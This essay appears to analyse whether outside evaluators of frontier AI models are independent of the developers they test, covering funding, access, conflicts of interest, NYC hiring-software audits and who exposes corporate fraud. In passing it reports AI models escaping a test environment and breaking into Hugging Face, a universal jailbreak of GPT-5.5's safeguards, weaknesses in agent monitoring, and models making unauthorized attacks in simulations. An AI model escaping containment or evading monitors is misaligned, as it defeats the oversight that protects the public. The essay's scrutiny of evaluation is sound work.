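Most AI evaluators need the developer's permission before they can start, whereas the FDA can see a drug company's trial data without the company's consent. In the worked example, the evaluator expected to lose 20 if it reported a fault and only 5, from the resulting harm, if it kept quiet. In practice, an evaluator that reports a fault could lose a fee, access to the next model, its place among the testers the developer chooses, or its staff's chances of a job at the developer.

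### A small field with few funders

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, traces every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organization that ran it and to that organization's funders. Developers ran 68 percent of the 519 evaluations themselves, and outsiders ran the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. Much of their funding comes from a small set of foundations, companies and governments, and is significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

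The map includes only the links that evaluators and funders disclose, so it probably misses some. Comparing the map with chance is also a weak test, because so few foundations pay for AI safety work that the money would be concentrated even if no funder cared what the evaluators found. A count of evaluations also doesn't measure how much each one affected the decision to release a model.

Developers have few AI evaluators to choose from, which makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues name only four specialized private evaluators as examples (METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular), and these often focus on different risks. But the evaluators also have few companies to study, so an evaluator that lost access to one company would lose a large part of its work.

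### The agreements of autumn 2026

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested models remotely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early exceptions. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluators couldn't query the model involved, and they had so much material to review that they had to leave a lot of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

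In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Anthropic and other companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture on September 18. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reported that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks, as an evaluator, and said Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto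 their conclusions.

OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes many of the terms. Two of the evaluators published their own accounts, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

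| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Six people with employee-like access |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Models, their alignment and their safeguards | Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to escape human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
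| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no published results on internal-only models |

OpenAI's program is narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

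### A standard for independence

The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organizations that includes METR and Transluce, has tried to supply such standards. Its AEF-1 lists minimum conditions for an independent evaluation. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarizes these conditions. The evaluator needs enough time, computing power and access to the model, and must control what it tests, how it tests it and how it presents the results. The developer may not control the evaluator's organization or finances, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest. Evaluators can use a checklist at the end of AEF-1 to show readers which conditions they met.

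The forum also published an open letter on September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), with more than 100 signers. It calls for:

- evaluators that AI companies don't own or govern, and that take no payment contingent on their findings
- several evaluators at each company, free to disagree in public
- openness about methods, findings and terms
- protection from retaliation over unflattering conclusions
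- the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees

Some signers work at Transluce, METR or SecureBio, so they helped write conditions for their own field. But several of those conditions would restrict evaluators as well as developers.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman criticized the forum in two essays. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that the forum's members are too entangled with the AI industry for the public to trust them. People involved in the forum responded by pointing him to the AEF-1 standard, which he then searched for loopholes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

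### Money

An evaluator can avoid depending on a developer's fee by refusing it. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR also took no payment for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, although it used free tokens, the units in which companies bill for model use. Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers their computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. When evaluators do accept money, OpenAI says the payment never depends on whether the results are positive, according to the marketing company Stan Ventures.

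A fee can make an evaluator dependent on its client even if the amount doesn't vary with the result, since a dissatisfied client can hire someone else next time. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Accenture has more at stake than the nonprofit evaluators because it also makes money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has a reason to want them to trust the models, including Anthropic's.

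Goodfire, which makes tools for studying the inside of AI models, has ties to two developers. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz welcomes Goodfire's work at OpenAI, though he thinks it looks much like contract work.

Bak-Coleman uses Goodfire to illustrate a gap in AEF-1. The standard bars the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it doesn't expressly bar a competitor. If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, Goodfire would have to disclose it under AEF-1 but could continue its work. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. A rival's influence would also tend to bias an evaluator toward finding faults, as it did in drug trials sponsored by competitors, rather than toward producing a clean report.

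In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that free tokens are a form of payment, because tokens are the main thing AI companies sell. Gyges accepts that METR would never resell them, but they still save it money on research, and the developer can stop supplying them. In their study of evaluation projects in Africa, Adan and colleagues similarly treat credits from a provider as only partly under the evaluator's control, but a grant as the evaluator's own resource.

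METR says it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably manage without free tokens for public models. But it can't buy access to unreleased models.

Gyges and Bak-Coleman also question where donations to evaluators come from. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a major funder of nonprofit AI work, and Gyges notes that its main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving also funded the organization that METR grew out of. According to Gyges, METR has mostly cut that tie, but it recently received $10 million from a RAND Corporation program that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects the money was always likely to reach METR but admits having no proof.

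Bak-Coleman objects that AEF-1 lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He expects defenders to reply that some of these donors have moved their shares into charities. He answers that the public would distrust a similar arrangement between oil companies and environmental inspectors, whatever the individuals intended.

A donor's stake in an AI company seems to tie an evaluator to that company less closely than a direct fee does. A donor with shares in Anthropic gains from a clean report on the company, but doesn't choose the tests or see the drafts, and may be giving out of fear of what AI could do. Evaluators could disclose their donors' stakes with little effort, which would let readers judge the link for themselves.

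### Access to the next model

An evaluator that takes no money from an AI company still needs the company to give it access. Gyges argues that METR's staff know Anthropic can remove them if they "don't play nice." Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's earlier argument that researchers who rely on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might endanger their future access, even if nobody censors them.

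Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1 can't deal with this problem, and he seems to be right. A checklist for one evaluation can record the access the evaluator had, but not what the evaluator hoped to get next. The open letter goes further by calling for protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding. But a developer can let an agreement expire without suing anyone or giving a reason.

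Transluce's agreement shows how this pressure could arise. Its staff start a six-week pilot at OpenAI in early December 2026. The two organizations intend to do a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but haven't settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its report on the pilot while it negotiates for the fuller assessment.

METR's history with Anthropic suggests that an evaluator can publicly criticize a developer without losing access. In October 2025, METR published a review that disagreed with parts of Anthropic's reasoning about whether its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic continued to work with METR, which published further reviews of its risk reports in March, May, October and November 2026. By then, Anthropic had given METR far more access than before. However, METR had agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion that the risk was low, so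 this history doesn't show how a developer would treat an evaluator whose findings delayed a release.

### How the developer chooses

As with credit ratings, a developer can get a favorable result from honest evaluators by choosing those likely to give one. It can also choose what they see. OpenAI must approve each member of the Transluce team and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

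Apollo Research can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo has to bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive, NPR reports. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules would discourage an employee who wants to report a problem quietly. OpenAI says that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it hasn't approved in advance.

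Some of these controls are reasonable, because OpenAI is letting outsiders see its unreleased models and training methods, and any company would want to know who they were. The company also doesn't appear to have picked easy subjects. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and Apollo will look for attempts by models to undermine oversight. Mowshowitz considers all four evaluators credible.

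The agreements also allow evaluators to describe some of the limits on their work. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, and will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo can publicly explain the conditions it worked under. These disclosures make it easier for readers to notice when an evaluator saw only part of the relevant evidence. Readers still can't learn from them which other evaluators the company considered or why it didn't choose them.

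### People who work on both sides

One question on AEF-1's checklist is whether staff working on an evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that someone who left the developer last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. Scientific journals usually look further back. *PNAS*, for example, treats interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant.

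He gives three examples:

- METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic included an evaluator who was in talks with Anthropic about a job.
- A researcher who had left OpenAI for METR worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI, and the report's AEF-1 checklist didn't mention the earlier job.
- A researcher who had consulted for OpenAI, and is listed as a contributor to the system card for its GPT-4o model, later coauthored a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

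The first example is the most serious because the evaluator stood to gain personally from Anthropic's goodwill during the work. But Bak-Coleman's source is the disclosure section of METR's own report. METR answered the checklist's question correctly and disclosed the job talks anyway. AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, which seems to cover job talks, so the checklist may be a bigger problem than the standard.

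Disclosure doesn't remove the conflict, however. Bak-Coleman contrasts AEF-1 with the rules of two American heart associations, which let an expert with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. He also criticizes AEF-1's treatment of ties through family, friends and colleagues. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that its shared research center also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the standards for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic.

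METR's conflict policy requires staff to write down the full details of any potential conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment." Many readers would probably trust an evaluator somewhat less if they knew that person was discussing a job with the company. How much less may depend on the evaluator's role, since METR's conclusions reflected the judgments of several people.

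Few people know how to evaluate a frontier model, and many of them learned by working for a company that builds one. A strict ban on hiring people from these companies would make an evaluator more independent, but the evaluator might miss more faults.

OpenAI's terms for embedded evaluators include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods." Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods mainly to protect trade secrets. A rule designed for that purpose might keep evaluators from joining a rival but let them join the company they had just evaluated. That could make them more dependent on that company, because it would become the easiest place for them to get a well-paid job.

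### Has dependence changed a finding?

All four kinds of dependence exist, and the companies and evaluators have documented many of the details. Nobody has yet shown that any of these dependencies changed a published finding about a frontier model. METR's work at Anthropic is the best available case study because METR has published so much about how it did the work.

The METR team, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time employees, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between mid-August and late October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's development of new AI. They interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on computing power, headcount, AI use and benchmark scores. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed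 that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

The result was less favorable to Anthropic than its public account. In August, Anthropic had said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version of the report was a speedup just below twofold, and the company conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

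An evaluator that only wanted to please its host would probably not have published these findings, which led to calls for new regulation, according to NPR. But Bak-Coleman calls the work a "pre-IPO assessment," and some investors may have welcomed the news that a company about to sell shares was progressing twice as fast. METR also agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the models it reviewed was low.

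Readers can't fully judge whether that agreement was justified. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic let it share its main conclusions freely but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster.

METR has also been open about how its earlier reviews changed. Its October 2025 *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) raised 3 significant and 9 minor problems, down from 6 significant and 17 minor in a previous draft. METR explains that Anthropic had fixed some of the problems, and that some in the final version were new. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic remained in the final version. METR thought that Claude Opus 4 could in theory be doing a good deal of simple, "instinctual" reasoning toward bad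 goals without Anthropic's tests making this obvious. When METR (2026) revised its review of a later Anthropic report, it published both versions and listed the differences.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives a similar account of another METR review. Anthropic had the right to veto it but removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was reading the draft. This is good evidence that Anthropic didn't alter the findings after seeing them. It can't show whether METR would have written a harsher draft about a company it never expected to work with again. Moore and colleagues found that auditors are often unconsciously biased. If evaluators are too, the bias would already be in the first draft.

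METR found weaknesses in the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI, but these findings are also limited evidence of its independence, because developers welcome news of weaknesses they can fix easily. A harder test would be reporting a fault that forced one of the companies to hold back a model.

Gyges's other main objection is that METR is too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people. This may be a more immediate problem than bias. More people and money could fix it, but an evaluator that is afraid of losing access may stay quiet however large it grows.

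Researchers could measure any bias much as Oostrom did for drugs, by asking evaluators with and without ties to a developer to test the same model for the same risk. Existing reports offer few such comparisons, because there are only roughly two outside evaluations per system card, often on different risks. Models that anyone can download would be the easiest place to start, because a developer can't withhold them from a critic. But the results might not apply to embedded evaluators, whose most important evidence comes from inside the company.

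## Why customers, investors and governments seldom ask for bad results

An evaluator that fears losing access might be bolder if someone with power over the developer wanted to hear bad news. Investors could refuse to fund a developer that hides its test results, customers could refuse to buy from it, and governments could forbid a release. They seldom do, because they mostly want evidence of safety that lets them invest, buy or approve the release.

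### Investors before and after they buy

Investors have the best reason to ask for bad results before they buy, when bad news lowers the price or prevents a mistake. Once they own shares, they lose money if a fault becomes public before they sell. US law helps prospective buyers by requiring a company to disclose its risks before it first sells shares to the public.

Anthropic made this disclosure on October 26, 2026, ahead of its November share offering. Its risk factors fill 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). They run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human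 extinction*).

The warnings that reporters quoted are general, though. Anthropic could warn, without running any new tests, that its models might develop faster than its safety measures. Such warnings also protect the company, since investors who knew of a danger will find it harder to sue over it.

An IPO filing exists to protect investors, so harm to outsiders matters only if it hurts the company through lawsuits, regulation or lost business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else. Anthropic told investors that it may face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. It also listed a serious incident at another AI company as a risk to itself,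 so its shareholders may not welcome bad news about a competitor either.

Large investment funds may be an exception, because they also own shares in companies that a fault would harm. Suppose a fund owns 10 percent of the developer in the earlier example, and 10 percent of the companies that would bear $200 million of the $390 million in outside harm. Through its stake in the developer, the fund would lose $12 million from a report but avoid $7.5 million in harm. It would avoid another $20 million in harm through the other companies, so it would gain $15.5 million overall and should want the report. But it can't examine the model and probably doesn't know that the fault exists. Anthropic's shares have traded only since November, so it is too early to tell how its investors would react to a bad safety report.

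### What customers pay for

A customer is unlikely to notice a rare fault in everyday use, and a manager who ordered an expensive test to find it might regret doing so, because finding the fault would create a written record that the company knew about it. A certificate from an outside examiner carries no such risk, and it would protect the manager after a failure even if the examiner had barely looked.

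There is little direct evidence about what corporate buyers ask of AI vendors. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, cites a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 54 percent of respondents were wary of AI, and argues that independent testing would build confidence. That may be true, but a certificate could build confidence too. *How can we effectively validate AI claims in software*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes vendors who promise a certain accuracy to investors and purchasing teams that cannot reliably check it. Its author was trying to build a business in this area, which is a reason for some caution.

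If customers badly wanted accurate test results for AI models, firms could make a living by selling them. *Why eval startups fail* (Liao, 2025) argues that these firms keep failing, partly because they have few possible customers. Software developers who understand what a benchmark score means can usually run the test themselves. Developers who don't understand it want a working product and have little use for a detailed comparison of models. Corporate executives pay for advice on which technology to buy, but Liao thinks they prefer very simple charts.

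Liao also blames competition for staff. The skills needed to design a good test are worth much more when used to improve models, where success can bring in hundreds of millions of dollars. For example, three researchers left their jobs testing AI agents at Epoch AI, a research group, to start a company that builds training tools. AI companies also try to raise their models' scores by training on the test questions, hiring the testers or offering them free computing power in return for better results.

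Liao makes an exception for safety testing, where some independent firms have survived. But much of their money comes from foundations, governments and AI developers, so their survival doesn't show that customers will pay for bad results. Some customers may want to know about faults and do the testing themselves. If they find one, they can choose another supplier without the developer's other customers ever hearing about it.

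### Employers who must audit their hiring software

The clearest measurements come from Local Law 144, a New York City law on software that screens job applicants. Most employers lease this software from vendors, so they are customers, like companies that buy access to an AI model. Since July 2023, employers that use certain tools have had to hire an independent auditor every year to check the tools for race and sex bias. They must also post a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

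The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, women's "impact ratio" is 40 percent divided by 50 percent, or 0.8. US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city law sets no minimum, so an employer can post a very low ratio and still comply.

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers. They found audits from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used software to score applicants. Others may have been waiting for an auditor, or posted the audit somewhere hard to find. Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. An employer that says the software's score counts no more than other factors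 doesn't need an audit, even if another employer using the same software does.

Employers also had a good reason not to look for bias. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost far more. Suppose an employer sees a 10 percent chance that an audit would reveal bias and lead to a lawsuit costing $2 million. Publishing the audit then costs the employer $200,000 on average, plus the auditor's fee. Skipping the audit is cheaper unless the employer expects at least a 37 percent chance of paying the maximum fine.

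Some employers took the safer option and stopped using the tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This may explain some of the missing audits. It would protect applicants if the software was biased, but not if the people who replaced it were just as biased, since the law doesn't require audits of human recruiters.

Employers that did publish audits mostly reported good results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) reports that 96 percent of the impact ratios in Wright and colleagues' sample were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues then collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. These 116 audits covered about 2 percent of the Fortune 500, and most didn't suggest discrimination either. The software may have been fair, or employers with bad results may have kept them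 private, as drug companies did with failed trials.

Even the published results may look better than they should, because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, which gives an acceptable ratio of 0.9. Another 100 applicants don't state their sex, and the tool advances only 20 of them. If they were all women, the true ratio would be 0.65. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data like this could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

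### A city department that found one problem

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was responsible for enforcing the law. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits other public agencies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement.

The department had checked the audits posted by 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). These concerned matters such as audit quality, the auditors' independence and whether employers had posted the results properly. A full investigation might have cleared some of the companies.

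Applicants also had trouble reporting problems. The Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring software, and 75 percent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had too few resources to do much more than respond to complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violators itself, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller's staff had found, though it said it might review some of them.

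A shortage of money probably explains part of this, since investigations take staff time even when someone else has supplied the leads. But the department had also failed to use its own enforcement workbook or to ask the city's technology office for help, and both would have been fairly cheap. Wright and colleagues thought the law gave the department no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller's staff concluded that it had this power and rarely used it. The department had little to gain from finding more violations, which would have meant more work and more conflict with employers, though it doesn't seem to have been hiding anything.

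### Governments that promote what they oversee

National governments have a larger stake in AI than the department had in hiring software. The US government wants to stay ahead of China, expects AI to bring rapid economic growth, and uses the models itself. In April 2026, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

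De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that in June, President Trump told a group led by the same agency to work out how the government would get early access to new models. His order, titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (Morgan Lewis, *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security*, 2026), covers both aims. An agency has good reason to learn about the weaknesses of a model it uses, but it may prefer that nobody else does, especially if the model is useful for spying. The government's main civilian testing center is also close to the industry. Hatheway points out that it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

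On September 29, Trump signed the White House accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, work with an "independent external auditor" to check them, and have a committee of each company's own board evaluate the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Duball adds that the controls should monitor what models can do and stop the models from hacking into other systems.

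The accord is voluntary, and the White House announced no way to enforce it. If an auditor finds something alarming, the company's own directors decide what to do. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other." The signers left open the possibility of turning the promises into law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described them as a start. But on the same day, Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI. A government that has promised this will find it awkward to receive a report calling for a delay.

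### A safeguard test that the UK couldn't finish

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked for bad results more actively. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the institute tested the safeguards meant to stop people from using the model for hacking. The test mattered because the institute considered GPT-5.5 the most capable model in the world on individual hacking tasks. It could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

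After six hours of work, the institute's experts had developed a "universal jailbreak," a method that got the model to help with every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI disclosed in the model's system card that it then updated the safeguards several times. But the version it gave the institute had a configuration problem, so OpenAI released the model without the institute being able to verify that the final safeguards worked.

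OpenAI had also hired outside experts to attack the safeguards, and the final version blocked every serious attack confirmed in that testing. This shows that OpenAI had closed the gaps its testers found. It is weaker evidence that the safeguards would block new attacks, which the institute had just shown it could develop in an afternoon.

Transformer argued that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, but conceded that the safeguards might well be strong and that OpenAI also monitors users and bans suspicious accounts. The configuration problem may have been an ordinary mistake. OpenAI could have fixed it and waited for another test, but it didn't have to. Such delays are hard to fit into a normal release. Some outside testers say they now get only days with a new model instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

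In this case, a government body wanted to find faults, found one, and told the developer. It had no power to make the developer wait, and no customer or investor seems to have insisted on a delay.

### Officials who do want bad news

Officials can also lose when a fault goes unreported, since voters may blame them for a disaster. In the worked example, the regulator bears only 5 of the harm and would lose 15 from a report. If officials expect a disaster to end their careers, their share of the harm could easily exceed 15, and they would want to know about the fault. This may partly explain why the US government expanded its testing agreements in May 2026, which Axios called a sharp change from its earlier emphasis on innovation without guardrails.

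But fear of blame can also make officials avoid reviewing models. If the government tested and approved a model that later causes an accident, officials share the blame, whereas if it never reviewed the model, they can say that the release was the company's decision. When the White House issued the June order, it insisted that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding. Officials could cite that statement after an accident to avoid blame.

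AISI has continued to publish unfavorable results. On September 28, 2026, it reported that in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks through software suppliers more often than OpenAI's earlier models. It has also published a report on an AI agent's unauthorized behavior during AISI's own testing, an incident it could have kept quiet to avoid embarrassment. The reports that OpenAI and Anthropic might withhold new models from AISI appeared at about the same time, but there is no evidence that AISI's findings were the reason.

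Some legislators also want to know more. Transformer reports that an Illinois bill would have the state verify whether AI companies follow their own safety policies. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires the city to study how hiring software and other algorithms affect employees and to publish the results. Sponsors risk little by ordering a study, however, and can take credit for it whatever the results. They face a harder decision later if the results give them a reason to restrict software that local employers like.

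The New York State Comptroller has gone further than most in looking for problems. Besides reviewing Local Law 144, the office found that the state's own agencies had no effective framework for governing AI, and in 2026 it criticized New York City for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The office's job is to find problems at other agencies, so reporting 17 potential violations makes it look better than reporting one. It doesn't buy or sell hiring software, and it doesn't have to persuade employers to cooperate with the next inspection.

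## Who does gain from finding an AI failure

Others besides the New York State Comptroller gain from bad news. A rival can win customers by exposing a fault, a journalist gets a story, and an investor who has bet against the company makes money. The argument's first premise was that only the developer, the evaluator, the customer and the regulator can examine a model closely enough to find the fault. If someone else can find it and would gain from doing so, the silence of those four matters much less. But besides a motive, the finder needs access to the evidence and the skill to understand it.

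### Who exposed large corporate frauds

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first revealed it. The company itself revealed 64 of the cases, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis, and others revealed the remaining 152.

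| Who revealed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| Stock analysts | about 14% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 7% |
| Law firms | 3% |
| Shareholders | 3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whose job includes checking company accounts, revealed fewer than a fifth of these frauds. Employees revealed the most because they come across evidence in their work. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, have a strong motive but mostly rely on public documents. Even their 14.5 percent is generous, because it includes cases where the only sign of a short seller was an unusual rise in bets against the company before the news broke.

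Money made a large difference to whether employees revealed fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15 to 30 percent of the money the government recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds there, compared with 14 percent in other industries, and the gap remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for other industry differences. Employees who won cases under the Act collected $46.7 million on average.

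Most people who exposed a fraud had no such reward. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 percent said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client around the time it came out, compared with about 15 percent when someone else exposed it. These people chose to speak up, so those who stayed silent may have expected worse.

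The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it can't show how many went undetected. Accounting fraud also leaves records that an employee or analyst can read, while a dangerous fault in a model may leave no trace until someone triggers it.

### Outsiders and employees with a motive

AI company employees have the best access and plenty of skill. But those who own shares would lose money from a damaging report, and employees would get a reward under the False Claims Act only if the developer had cheated the government, for example by lying about a model it sold to an agency. Even speaking privately with an evaluator can be difficult, as OpenAI's rules for Apollo Research show.

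Journalists usually need such an insider, as Reuters did for its reports on Meta's scam ads. They also favor big stories. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, the journalists' share rose from 13 to 24 percent. A technical weakness that hasn't hurt anyone yet may not interest an editor. It could interest an academic, who can publish a paper about it, but most academics can test only publicly available models.

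Victims have the strongest motive to find a failure, but they first have to notice the harm and trace it to a model. A hacked company may never learn which model helped the criminal. Lawyers have the same difficulty, although a lawsuit can make someone else's discovery more credible and help punish the AI company.

A short seller's gain depends on how far the share price falls, regardless of the harm to outsiders. In the worked example, a report cost the developer $120 million. If the company's value fell by that amount, a short seller who had bet against 1 percent of its shares would make $1.2 million. If the fault had a 20 percent chance of existing, it would be worth spending at most $240,000 to look for it. That could pay for tests of a public model, but not for access to the developer's records. For a very large company, the fall might also be too small to distinguish from ordinary daily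 price changes.

### Rivals that test each other's models

Rivals have more money and skill than anyone else on the list. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of each other's public models at the same time, covering misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and excessive flattery of users. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than its o3 to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs.

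This shows that competitors can find and publish each other's faults. But the two companies had agreed to the exercise, and the models were already on the market, so no release depended on the result.

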